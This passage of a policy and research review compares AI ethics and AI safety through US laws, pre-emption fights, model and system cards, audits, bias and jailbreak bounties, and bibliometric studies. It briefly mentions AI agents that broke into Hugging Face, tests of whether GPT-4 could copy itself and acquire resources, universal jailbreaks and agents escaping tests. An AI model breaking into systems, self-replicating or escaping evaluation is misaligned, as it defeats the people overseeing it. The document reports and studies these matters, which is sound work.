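A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which starts on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Neither law is about discrimination. A program that unfairly rejected a million job applicants would not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, which defines one as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries,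 or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying only on software to discipline or dismiss workers. But California's privacy regulator had just adopted rules on automated decisions that, from January 2027, will give people some rights to be notified and to opt out.

Colorado began with a duty to prevent discrimination and California with a duty to prevent catastrophe, but both ended with a duty to disclose. If one agenda had been winning at the other's expense, its supporters should have been able to keep their stronger bill.

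### The alliance against federal pre-emption

A more sweeping remedy for technology companies that object to state laws is for Congress to override them, which lawyers call pre-emption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The moratorium threatened both Colorado's law on discrimination and New York's bill on catastrophic risk, so the ethics and safety communities both had reason to oppose it.

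More than 100 organisations signed a letter against the moratorium that May, including the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, and the Alphabet Workers Union. Forty state attorneys general from both parties sent another. From the safety side, Amodei argued in the New York Times that ten years was too long when AI was changing so fast. Encode, a youth organisation that also campaigned against the moratorium, belonged to both traditions. Its founder started it in 2020 to oppose the use of risk scores like COMPAS in California's bail system, and by 2024 it was co-sponsoring SB 1047.

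On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The margin makes the alliance look stronger than it was, because a compromise had collapsed shortly before the vote and even Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass the moratorium, voted to remove it. Child-safety campaigners, musicians who feared imitation by AI, and conservatives who wanted to protect states' powers also helped the two communities defeat it.

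The administration continued its efforts against state AI laws with an executive order on 11 December 2025. The order set up a task force to sue states and denied some broadband money to those with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It cited Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination as an example of a bad law. But the White House also opposed state laws about catastrophic risk. In February 2026 it told Utah legislators that a frontier AI bill by Republican Doug Fiefia was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the state Senate.

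In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and, in exchange, required frontier companies to undergo regular outside audits. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), CAISI would have licensed the auditors, who would have assessed catastrophic risk.

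Both sides disliked the draft, for different reasons. Unions and consumer advocates objected to the freeze, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group complained in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze, warning that the industry would use it in court to get other state measures struck down.

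These objections show a weakness in the alliance. Congress could satisfy a safety group by toughening the audits and keeping the freeze, but unions would still lose the state laws they rely on. The two communities have easily united against pre-emption because Congress has so far offered little in exchange. If it offered a strong federal law on catastrophic risk, safety groups would have to decide whether to give up other people's protections to get it.

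The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, reduces this conflict. It would require audits of large frontier developers every six months. The only duties it would stop states from adding for AI developers are those on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate employers and landlords who use AI. In November Trahan proposed going further with "floor preemption", under which any state law more protective than the federal one would remain in force.

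Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that she may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, describes a debate on 1 December at which Fiefia suggested that the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while the states keep matters such as deepfakes, fraud and children's safety.

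### Displacement or deregulation?

This is where the main instruments stood in early December 2026:

| Instrument | Main agenda | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights | Rights | Never binding |
| Executive Order 14110 | Both | Revoked |
| Colorado's 2024 law | Rights | Replaced before it took effect |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Rights | Starts January 2027, without impact assessments |
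| Illinois' employment law | Rights | In force |
| California's SB 1047 | Catastrophic risk | Vetoed |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | Starts January 2027 |
| EU high-risk duties | Mostly rights | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU general-purpose rules | Mostly catastrophic risk | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
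| FRONTIER Act | Catastrophic risk | Not yet passed |

Silva and Oduro argue that AI safety displaced AI ethics because safety's money and political influence moved attention, in the United States and abroad, away from harms the public already suffers and toward existential threats. Policy outcomes fit their account fairly well. In Britain, in the EU's code and in Trump's Action Plan, officials kept the catastrophic risks and dropped or demoted discrimination. But Silva and Oduro measured research papers, which cannot show why a government changed a law.

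Deregulation explains more of what happened. Trump revoked an order that served both agendas, and his administration fought a discrimination law in Colorado and a frontier bill in Utah. The people who weakened Colorado's law were mainly businesses, a governor worried about its cost and federal officials hostile to the idea of algorithmic discrimination. It is hard to see how the law would have fared better if nobody had ever warned about superintelligence. (Musk complicates this, since he signed the pause letter and supported SB 1047, and his company sued over Colorado's law. xAI also had an ordinary commercial reason to do so.)

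Deregulation, however, set back the ethics agenda more than the safety agenda. A law on frontier models applies to a handful of very rich companies, while Colorado's first law would have applied to any business that used AI to hire or lend, so it had many more opponents. Governments can also describe cyberattacks and biological weapons as threats to national security, which persuades politicians who dislike regulation. The agents that broke into Hugging Face gave legislators a new reason to regulate frontier models just as the rights-based laws were being delayed.

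Efforts to regulate catastrophic risk therefore recovered from the setbacks of 2024 and 2025 sooner than efforts to regulate discrimination did. One concern directly displaced the other mainly where officials had to choose a few priorities, as they did in setting the British institute's remit and the code's list of four risks. Legislatures can more easily address both. If Congress passes the FRONTIER Act with Trahan's floor, the United States will have a binding federal law on catastrophic risk and no new federal law on algorithmic discrimination, but Illinois and Colorado will keep their own discrimination laws.

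## Which working practices did AI safety take over from AI ethics?

The new laws on frontier models require developers to publish safety documents and report incidents. AI ethics researchers had been designing documents and audits for AI systems since about 2018. Footnotes or people's careers show that AI safety took some of its practices from AI ethics. Other practices are similar because both fields borrowed from older industries, such as aviation and computer security.

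### From datasheets to system cards

Timnit Gebru used to design electronic circuits. Circuit designers choose parts by reading datasheets, which list each part's test results and recommended uses, so that nobody puts a component meant for railways into a life-support machine. In an interview for The Markup's *Building Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2022), she complained that AI developers built models and released them without any such information.

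*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed a similar document for the data that models learn from. The creators of a dataset would answer questions under seven headings, from why they made it to who will maintain it. The questions include who paid for the dataset, whether the people in it consented, and which tasks it should not be used for. Gebru and her colleagues wanted people, not software, to fill in the answers, because they hoped the questions would make people think before collecting any data.

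The researchers tested their datasheet questions on product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid the section on legal and ethical considerations, so the researchers moved its questions to other sections. On lawyers' advice, they also stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for relevant facts instead. These changes made datasheets easier for companies to accept, but readers had to work out for themselves whether anyone had broken the law. By January 2020, Microsoft, Google and IBM were all testing datasheets internally.

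In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) designed the model card, a one- or two-page document describing a trained model. They wanted developers to report results separately for different groups of people, and for combinations such as age and race. A buyer of Microsoft's face classifier would then have seen the high error rate for darker-skinned women that *Gender Shades* found, as well as the average. The paper compares this to car crash tests, which used dummies with typical female characteristics only after researchers had found that women were more likely to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. It also suggests that people affected by a model could use its card to seek a remedy. However, Mitchell and colleagues let companies keep proprietary training methods secret, and accepted that some would not describe their training data.

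Both documents are now common. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face and found that having a card moderately increased a model's downloads, though developers often left the sections on limitations and evaluation empty. *SAFARI* (2026), a collection of 3,534 stereotypes from sub-Saharan Africa, comes with a data card, a shorter form of datasheet. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) concludes that datasheets need only a few more questions to cover security.

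OpenAI adopted model cards early, publishing one with the full version of GPT-2 in November 2019 and crediting Mitchell's paper. The *GPT-4 System Card*, released with the model in March 2023, names three inspirations in a footnote: model cards, the "system cards" that Meta had introduced the year before, and OpenAI's own document on the risks of its image generator DALL·E 2. A system card covers both the model and the measures around it, such as usage policies and monitoring. OpenAI repeated the footnote that autumn in its *DALL·E 3 System Card*. These citations document a link between OpenAI's main safety document and the earlier work of the Ethical AI team at Google, a rival company that had by then fired both of the team's leaders.

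The GPT-4 system card put the concerns of both fields in one list of risks. The list included "harms of representation, allocation, and quality of service", which are AI ethics terms for stereotyping, unfair decisions and products that work worse for some people. It also included weapons, cyberattacks and "risky emergent behaviors", such as a model seeking power. The evidence on bias was mostly qualitative, though, and OpenAI acknowledged that the model still reinforced social biases.

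### What a system card of 2026 contains

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, is about 200 pages long. Here is how its chapters compare with the nine headings of the original model card:

| Original model card | Claude Opus 4.6 system card |
|---|---|
| Model details | Introduction |
| Intended use | No chapter, but a separate usage policy |
| Factors, such as groups of people | No chapter |
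| Metrics; evaluation data; quantitative analyses | Spread through the chapters of test results |
| Training data | A general description in the introduction |
| Ethical considerations | Partly covered under safeguards, with tests for bias |
| Caveats and recommendations | No chapter |
| No equivalent | Agentic safety; alignment; the model's own welfare; tests for catastrophic risk |

The new chapters come from AI safety and contain far more evidence about the model's behaviour than Mitchell and colleagues asked for. The main loss is the "Factors" heading, where developers were to say which groups they had compared.

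Anthropic tests its models for stereotypes. In one standard test, a grandfather and his grandson are trying to book a taxi by phone, and the model has to say which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The right answer is that nobody can tell. This checks what the model assumes about old people, but not whether it gives older users worse answers.

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), on a version of GPT-4 that could interpret images, came closer to the original idea. It reported how accurately the model recognised people's race, sex and age, with error bars showing the lowest and highest scores for any group. Readers could see how big the gap was but not which group scored lowest. OpenAI also made the model refuse most requests to guess such traits, since even equal accuracy might not prevent harm.

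Results by demographic group are harder to produce for a chatbot than for a face classifier, because a chatbot does thousands of different tasks and usually doesn't know who is using it. But a lack of methods can't fully explain why such results are rare, since developers can vary a user's name or dialect and compare the answers. OpenAI's researchers did this with names in 2024 and found no overall difference in quality between groups.

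Gebru's explanation was that managers would rather not know about bias. She told The Markup that a company has to fix any bias it finds, but can claim ignorance if it never looks. She also no longer expected companies to hire five people instead of one to write the documents, or to delay a product by years, unless the law made them.

The audience has also changed. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) reports a concern that the original cards already suited practitioners and regulators better than the people a model affects. Someone wronged by a model is even less likely to find the relevant page in a 200-page document.

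### Auditing from inside and outside

*Gender Shades* could show customers a product's flaws only after it went on sale. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposed that companies also audit their products before release. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google, including Gebru and Mitchell. The ninth, Deborah Raji, had run the follow-up to *Gender Shades* and was at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies.

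They illustrated their procedure with an invented photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile:

1. **Scoping.** The auditors ask what the booth is for, whom it could harm and which of the company's ethical principles apply.
2. **Mapping.** They interview the people who built it and list how it might fail. It might not work for autistic people who express emotion differently, or for people who do not usually smile in photographs.
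3. **Collecting documents.** They gather the model card and datasheet, or have the engineers write them if they are missing. The datasheet shows that 78% of the faces in the training photographs belong to people aged 45 or under.
4. **Testing.** They try to make the detector fail in the ways they have listed, then rank each risk by its likelihood and severity.
5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the company's principles and agree on repairs. The engineers might retrain the detector on more varied faces and ask customers before switching it on.

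The other example was a program that screens families for child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could lead to a child's death, so the auditors might recommend cancelling the project.

Much of this came from safety engineering. The list of possible failures is a standard tool in aerospace, and the file in which auditors keep every document is modelled on one that American law requires medical device makers to keep. Raji and colleagues believed nobody had yet used such a list to study ethical risks in large commercial AI systems. AI safety and AI ethics teams that now use similar forms may both have got them from aircraft engineers.

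Internal auditors can see a model's training data and earlier versions, which companies usually hide from outsiders. But they work for the company they audit, and Raji and colleagues warned that an audit could become a way to protect the company's reputation. External auditors are more independent but can often do little more than query the finished product.

Outside testing of frontier models began with a different question, whether a model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI had the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a safety non-profit, test it for this ability, and ARC concluded that the model probably did not have it yet. ARC's testing team later became METR, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

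The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September 2026 would combine inside access with independence, but the evidence that this idea came from AI ethics is weak. Amodei modelled the evaluators on bank supervisors, and Raji's team had also studied financial auditing, so each could have arrived at the idea through banking.

Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system as an enemy would, is older than both fields and came from computer security and military exercises where one team plays the opponent. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for red-teaming in August 2022 and eventually consulted more than 50 people, including specialists in fairness and nuclear risk. AI ethics contributed some of the expertise but not the method. OpenAI also acknowledged that its testers were mostly highly educated people with ties to English-speaking Western countries, which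 probably affected the risks they looked for.

### Incident records

The AI Incident Database opened in November 2020 with support from the Partnership on AI. Its founder, Sean McGregor, wanted AI developers to learn from past failures as airlines and security engineers do. Anyone can submit an incident, and editors add news reports about it to the public database.

One of these reports describes how OpenAI let selected companies use GPT-3 commercially while scholars were still testing it for bias. Sandhini Agarwal of OpenAI's policy team told the reporter that "maybe that should change for future models". The reporter thought OpenAI's more cautious release of DALL·E 2 was an improvement.

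AI safety also deserves some credit for keeping such records. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, published a timeline of AI failures in 2016, four years before the database opened. In 2020, Miles Brundage of OpenAI and dozens of co-authors recommended sharing information about AI incidents, along with outside audits, red-teaming and bounties for finding bias or safety problems. So people concerned with advanced AI were considering all these practices before GPT-4.

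Incident reporting for frontier models serves a similar purpose to the database, but the law has made it narrower and more private. Under California's SB 53, developers report to the state's emergency services office, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. A loss-of-control accident that injured someone would count as an incident, but a wrongful arrest caused by face recognition would not, though it could appear in the public database. Confidentiality may persuade companies to disclose more, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the same fault recurs.

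### From bias bounties to a safe harbour

Software companies have long paid outsiders who report security flaws. In 2021 Twitter's ethics team, under Rumman Chowdhury, offered similar rewards for finding bias in the company's photo-cropping program. Bogdan Kulynych won the first prize of $3,500 by generating artificial faces and showing that the program was biased toward younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned ones.

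Chowdhury then applied this kind of public testing to language models. In August 2023 she helped run an event at DEF CON, a hackers' conference in Las Vegas, where more than 2,000 people tried to make models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others misbehave. Her work on both is a documented link between the fields. The flaws that companies pay people to find have changed, however. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a single trick that gets past a model's safeguards on many subjects, including biological weapons and cyberattacks.

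People who test a product without the company's permission can get into legal trouble or lose their accounts. Researchers who audited websites for discrimination faced these risks early, because they needed fake profiles to see whether a site treated Black and white users differently. Websites generally forbid such profiles, and American computer crime law seemed to make breaking the sites' rules a crime. Several researchers sued the government in 2016, and in 2020 a federal judge ruled that breaking a website's terms of service was not in itself a crime under that law. The ruling did not stop companies from closing researchers' accounts.

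In March 2024 a group led by Shayne Longpre of MIT asked AI companies to provide a "safe harbour" by promising not to sue people who test models in good faith and report faults responsibly, or suspend their accounts. Arvind Narayanan co-wrote the proposal, and Raji signed the accompanying open letter along with people from both communities. They had a practical reason to agree, because a researcher who checks whether a model produces racist images and one who checks whether it helps to make a weapon may both lose their accounts for breaking the same rule.

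The proposal drew on computer security, where such promises are common, but people from AI ethics clearly contributed. The EU's 2025 code of practice adopted some of the idea. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise not to take legal action against independent evaluators who follow certain rules while testing a model they have been given access to.

### Thresholds for weapons, but rarely for discrimination

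A model card informs people about a model but does not commit the developer to any action. Developers make such commitments in frontier safety frameworks, which list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a model must have if tests show it has reached a threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) came with a scorecard, based on the company's framework, that rated each risk from "low" to "critical". OpenAI would release a model only if the rating was "medium" or below with safeguards in place, and would develop it further only if the rating was "high" or below.

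This practice came from within AI safety, chiefly from ARC and Anthropic in 2023. Some developers and government researchers also want safety cases, a method from safety engineering that operators of nuclear power stations and offshore oil platforms use. The developer has to argue, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case is more demanding than filling in a card, because an inspector can reject the argument if one step fails.

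Silva and Oduro observe that most of these frameworks have no threshold for racial discrimination, so they would not require action even if a model repeatedly disadvantaged Black people in housing or employment. The two exceptions are NVIDIA's framework, which covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an independent AI ethics committee for mandatory review, and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory results from ordinary use.

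Developers can reply that they deal with discrimination under other policies and existing law. That is reasonable if those policies can also delay a release. A company that tests for bias but sets no threshold for release can publish a bad result and release the model anyway.

A threshold for discrimination would be difficult but possible to set. A developer could hold back a model if it ranked identical job applications lower under Black-sounding names by more than a fixed amount, but somebody would have to choose that amount. Raji and colleagues raised this problem in 2020, when they asked how close to equal a program's results must be before auditors accept it. They pointed out that safety engineers routinely decide how much risk is tolerable, and suggested that AI ethics could develop similar standards. Frontier developers now set thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks, but most have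 not tried to set one for discrimination.

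## How separate are the two bodies of research, when measured?

Practices such as the model card spread from AI ethics to AI safety, but that does not mean that the two groups of researchers collaborate or read each other's papers. Three studies have tried to measure the separation by looking at who writes papers with whom, whether papers discuss the other field, and whose harm the papers mention.

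### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from FAccT, AIES, the largest machine learning meetings and other conferences. They searched these for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, which left 11,831 papers, then used a language model to discard those not mainly about either field, which left 6,442. They then drew a network of authors with at least two of these papers, linking any two who had written one together.

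In this network, 83.1% of the links joined two people in the same field. Network researchers call the tendency to associate with similar people homophily. The percentage means little unless we know what share of links would fall within a field by chance.

In a made-up example, four safety researchers have written papers in a ring: Ann with Bob, Bob with Carol, Carol with Dan, and Dan with Ann. Four ethics researchers form another ring, and two more papers each link someone in one ring to someone in the other. Eight of the ten links are within a field, so homophily is 80%. If the links stayed the same but the eight field labels were dealt out at random, only 4.3 links would fall within a field on average, because each person shares a label with three of the other seven. There are 35 ways to divide eight people into two groups of four, and only the real division keeps as many as eight links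 inside the groups. Random labels would therefore produce 80% about once in 35 shuffles.

Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels on their network 1,000 times, and the share of links within a field was almost never as high as in the original network. If links were random and the two groups were of similar size, about half the links would fall within a field.

This test is too easy to pass, however, because the labels and the links come from the same papers. When two people write about deceptive AI together, the paper links them and also counts towards labelling both as safety researchers. Even if people chose co-authors without regard to field, more than half of the links would probably fall within a single field. The percentages reported for each field (73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics) also fit the overall figure only if there were just two groups. So Roytburg and Miller seem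 to have assigned the "mixed" authors, about half the network, to one side or the other. The figure for people who work in only one field could be quite different.

They found a smaller gap when they measured the distance between researchers. Counting each shared paper as one step, they could connect 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher within five steps, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the field labels. But they could connect only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, compared with 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers, so a typical ethics researcher was slightly further from others in the same field than from safety researchers. This seems to reflect looser connections within ethics more than a division between the fields. Within seven steps, the share of cross-field pairs they could connect differed from the average for same-field pairs by one percentage point,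 which was not statistically significant.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the fields is fragile because it depends on a few people. The 1% of authors with the most links lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When the field labels were shuffled, they still lay on 52.9%, so most of this concentration is unrelated to the division between the two fields. A few prolific authors connect most of the others, as in many research networks. Removing the 100 best-connected authors cut the figure for the top 1% to zero, but this also happened with shuffled labels.

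(The abstract says that 5% of *papers* account for more than 85% of the bridging connections. The study's text and tables attribute this to 5% of *authors*, and the mistake is still there in Roytburg and Miller's published version of July 2026.)

### Who discusses whom

In a study released in March 2026 and later revised, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined 3,555 papers to see whether people who never write together still read and answer each other. The 1,775 ethics papers were everything FAccT and AIES had published since 2018. No conference plays the same role for AI safety, so they collected 1,780 safety papers, including preprints, from an earlier collection and the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

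A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement meant how far the paper discussed the other field's positions, or the relation between the fields. Integration meant how far it brought their concerns together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treated 3 and 4 as high, which gave four modes:

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
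|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

(The table leaves out 19 papers whose full text was not online.)

A coexisting paper covers the concerns of both fields without discussing the tension between them. A bridging paper might use a safety method, such as training a model on people's preferences, to examine whose values the model should follow. A confronting paper rejects the other field's framing, for instance by arguing that people who fear loss of control credit AI systems with abilities they often lack.

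Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, but only 26 ethics papers and 6 safety papers were. The comparison also leaves out arguments on LessWrong and similar forums. If Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had included forum posts, the difference might have shrunk or even reversed.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define "disengagement" as a deliberate refusal to engage, but they measured it by low scores, which a paper also gets if it simply has another subject. They instructed the model to give a safety paper that also covers fairness a 1 for engagement unless it addresses AI ethics as a field. The 95.4% is therefore a good measure of lack of engagement, but it does not show whether that was deliberate. In 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers there was no reference to the other field, and most of the rest mentioned it only in passing.

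### Whose harm the papers mention

Silva and Oduro (2026) examined the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. AI safety grew from 34 papers (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 (6.4%), overtaking AI ethics, which stayed between 5% and 7% throughout. Only 11% of the safety abstracts mentioned harm that AI does to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics abstracts. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, six of them only as a feature of a dataset, and none named Black communities.

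Silva and Oduro set out to test Sylvia Wynter's argument about "Man" on the research itself. Wynter traces this narrow idea of humanity to colonial Europe, which defined the human by contrast with Black and Indigenous people. From her argument they derived three predictions, and for each they specified a result that would count against it:

- Research on racial harm would stay out of the conferences where safety research was growing. Of 254 papers focused on race, 55% appeared at three ethics conferences, which published 2.5% of all the papers.
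- Safety research would rely on tests of models more than on evidence from people. Automated measurements appeared in 94% of safety papers and studies of people in about 1%.
- Researchers would describe racial harm as bias and not as a safety problem. Only 3 of the 254 papers used the vocabulary of safety for it.

All three predictions came true, but they also follow from a much more mundane theory. Someone who studies how a model stores grammar has no reason to mention race or any other fact about people. The results would support Wynter's argument in particular only if researchers left out race more than they left out people in general.

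In the published counts, about 440 ethics papers mention race, which is 13% of the number that mention harm to people. At the same ratio, about 33 safety papers would mention race, and only 8 do. On this rough comparison, safety papers do seem to mention race less, relative to how often they mention harm to people. But Silva and Oduro's classification rules probably account for some of the difference, because they class most research on social bias in language models as ethics. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this and therefore also recorded each paper's vocabulary separately from its class.

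The 11% also leaves out abstracts whose only mention of harm is catastrophic risk, because Silva and Oduro did not count that as a mention of harm to people. An abstract that warned only of human extinction would be in the other 89%. That is reasonable for measuring who gets named, but it would be wrong to conclude that nine in ten safety researchers do not care what happens to people.

Their most persuasive evidence is a handful of papers on measures meant to make models safer. The papers found that toxic-language filters and some alignment training harmed racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. A filter that blocks ordinary speech because of its dialect isn't working properly, and an engineer could call that a safety fault, but the papers presented it as an ethics problem.

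In the same data, only 28 safety papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about controlling untrustworthy AI, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Nearly three-quarters dealt with how models work inside, how to attack them, or how to train them to behave. The field's conference papers therefore differ from the common picture of AI safety, especially the one given by open letters about extinction.

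### How definitions and software shape the results

Researchers have drawn the line between the fields in different places, and some have drawn none. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, counted publications up to 2019 and treated AI ethics as a branch of AI safety, with fairness and privacy among the technical topics. Under their definition, any gap between ethics and the rest of AI safety would be a gap within a single field.

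The recent studies disagree too, mainly about which papers count as safety. Silva and Oduro compared their classifications with Roytburg and Miller's for 4,317 papers that both studies covered. The two studies agreed on 81.1% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller called ethics, but on only 27.3% of those they called safety. Silva and Oduro classed most of the rest as work on reliability or as general machine learning. Their finding that safety overtook ethics in 2025 therefore depends on a narrow definition of safety, and a broader one would have shown safety overtaking ethics earlier.

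Keywords cause a different problem, because Roytburg and Miller's safety terms include "testing" and "validation", which also appear in papers about fairness. When they tested their keyword lists on 75 unrelated papers, the ethics terms matched 56% of them and the safety terms matched 41.3%. The language model then removed most irrelevant papers, but the keywords still determined how much each remaining paper, and its authors, counted as safety or ethics.

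Which papers a study includes also matters. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, and Silva and Oduro left out both preprints and workshops, where much AI safety research circulates. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh included safety preprints but took their ethics papers only from FAccT and AIES. Silva and Oduro found that about two-thirds of ethics papers appear at general conferences, and that almost half of those at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the biggest, are about privacy. A study restricted to FAccT and AIES therefore misses many of the ethics researchers whose work is closest to engineering and may be the most relevant to AI safety.

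All three studies used language models to classify papers. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested the risks of this by repeating 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models. Even the best models led to a wrong statistical conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses. The error rate was highest, approaching 70%, for results close to the usual significance threshold of *p* = 0.05. Newer models may do better, but this pattern suggests which findings are more reliable. A difference as large as 78% against 11% would remain even if many abstracts were mislabelled, but the finding that safety papers do more bridging than ethics papers, with a *p* of 0.035, might not.

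Human checks provide some support for the model's labels, but none of it is very strong. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, including every paper the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes. Where they disagreed with the model, they read its reasons and changed their own score if the reasons persuaded them. This raised agreement on engagement from 0.48 to 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the second figure is not an independent test. They checked only 100 of the papers labelled as disengaged. If the model had missed engagement in just 2% of all the papers with that label, about 67 more would belong with the 163 in the rare modes.

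Silva and Oduro had a second model label samples of the papers in their study. The two models differed on 131 labels, and one author judged these, agreeing with the original model on 96. This check cannot catch mistakes that both models made.

### Hostility or ordinary specialisation?

Most scientists ignore most of the work in neighbouring fields. A researcher who makes image classifiers resistant to tampering has little reason to cite a study of how tenants appeal against a rejection, and leaving it out is not a deliberate slight. None of the three studies compared safety and ethics with another pair of neighbouring fields, such as computer vision and robotics, so nobody can say whether 95.4% is unusually high.

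Specialisation probably explains most of the lack of engagement between the two fields. About a fifth of the disengaged papers dealt with making models robust against errors and attacks, but none of the 59 bridging or 32 confronting papers did. The fields meet mainly over questions of value. About a third of bridging papers discussed moral reasoning, compared with a tenth of disengaged ones. Less than 1% of papers are openly hostile. Even the papers that engage seldom dismiss a risk or a remedy outright. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found this in 1.4% of cases, though they coded views about particular risks and remedies, not about the other field.

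Published papers are poor evidence of how much hostility there is between the fields. Someone who thinks the other field is worthless will probably not write a conference paper about it, and if they do, reviewers may remove the rudest sentences. A list of references doesn't show whether an author ignored the other field out of contempt or lack of interest. To find out, researchers would have to interview people, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recognise, or look at papers on a problem that both fields study.

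Both fields work on explaining a model's decisions. People in AI ethics want explanations that someone refused a loan can use to challenge the refusal, while people in AI safety want to find out what a model is computing before it does something dangerous. If papers on this shared problem cite the other field no more often than papers on unrelated subjects do, specialisation does little to explain why the fields are separate. Roytburg and Miller identify explanation as common ground, as do Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, but neither study made that comparison.

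## What attempts have been made to bring the two sides together?

Baum, and Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, made the earliest proposals for cooperation. They mainly asked people to notice that their concerns were connected. Later proposals are more specific about what the two sides would have to share, and some require much less than others.

### A policy without a shared reason

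Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, make the least demanding proposal. They borrow the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, in which people agree on a practical result without agreeing on why it is right. Countries with very different philosophies adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in this way. Stix and Maas recommend such agreements when a problem is urgent and the underlying disagreement will not end soon.

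They feared that a public quarrel would reduce AI policy to a caricature, as a quarrel between two scientists had done to nanotechnology in 2003. They preferred the example of the scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s. These scientists kept to a few agreed goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting such defences.

They suggest four areas for AI: military AI, disinformation, the publication of research that people could misuse, and protecting citizens from hidden manipulation. Someone in AI ethics might want this protection because companies and governments already use data to steer people's behaviour. A longtermist might want it because a future government could use the same tools to make its own values permanent.

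Mandatory incident reporting is not on their list, but it shows how such an agreement can work and how it can fail. Suppose a bill would require AI companies to report serious incidents to a regulator. An ethics campaigner supports it because a woman wrongly refused benefits by a program could use the reports to show that it had done the same to others. A safety researcher supports it because the regulator would hear about AI agents that escape from tests before one does lasting damage. They can lobby together without ever discussing superintelligence. But the bill would not help the woman if its definition of an incident left out unfair decisions or if the reports were confidential. California's SB 53 has both limitations.

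Stix and Maas expected this kind of trouble. They warn that such agreements are brittle, because nobody has worked out their limits in advance, and that a badly drafted one may commit people only to a vague principle such as "responsible AI development". Agreeing on one too early could also cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy.

The joint letter on the EU's code, the call for a safe harbour and the alliance against federal pre-emption fit that description, since in each case people with different fears asked for the same thing. But nothing suggests that the organisers got the idea from a paper. An article in Lawfare goes further, arguing that the two sides' reasons seldom conflict, because present and future harms both call for oversight of AI from design to deployment and beyond.

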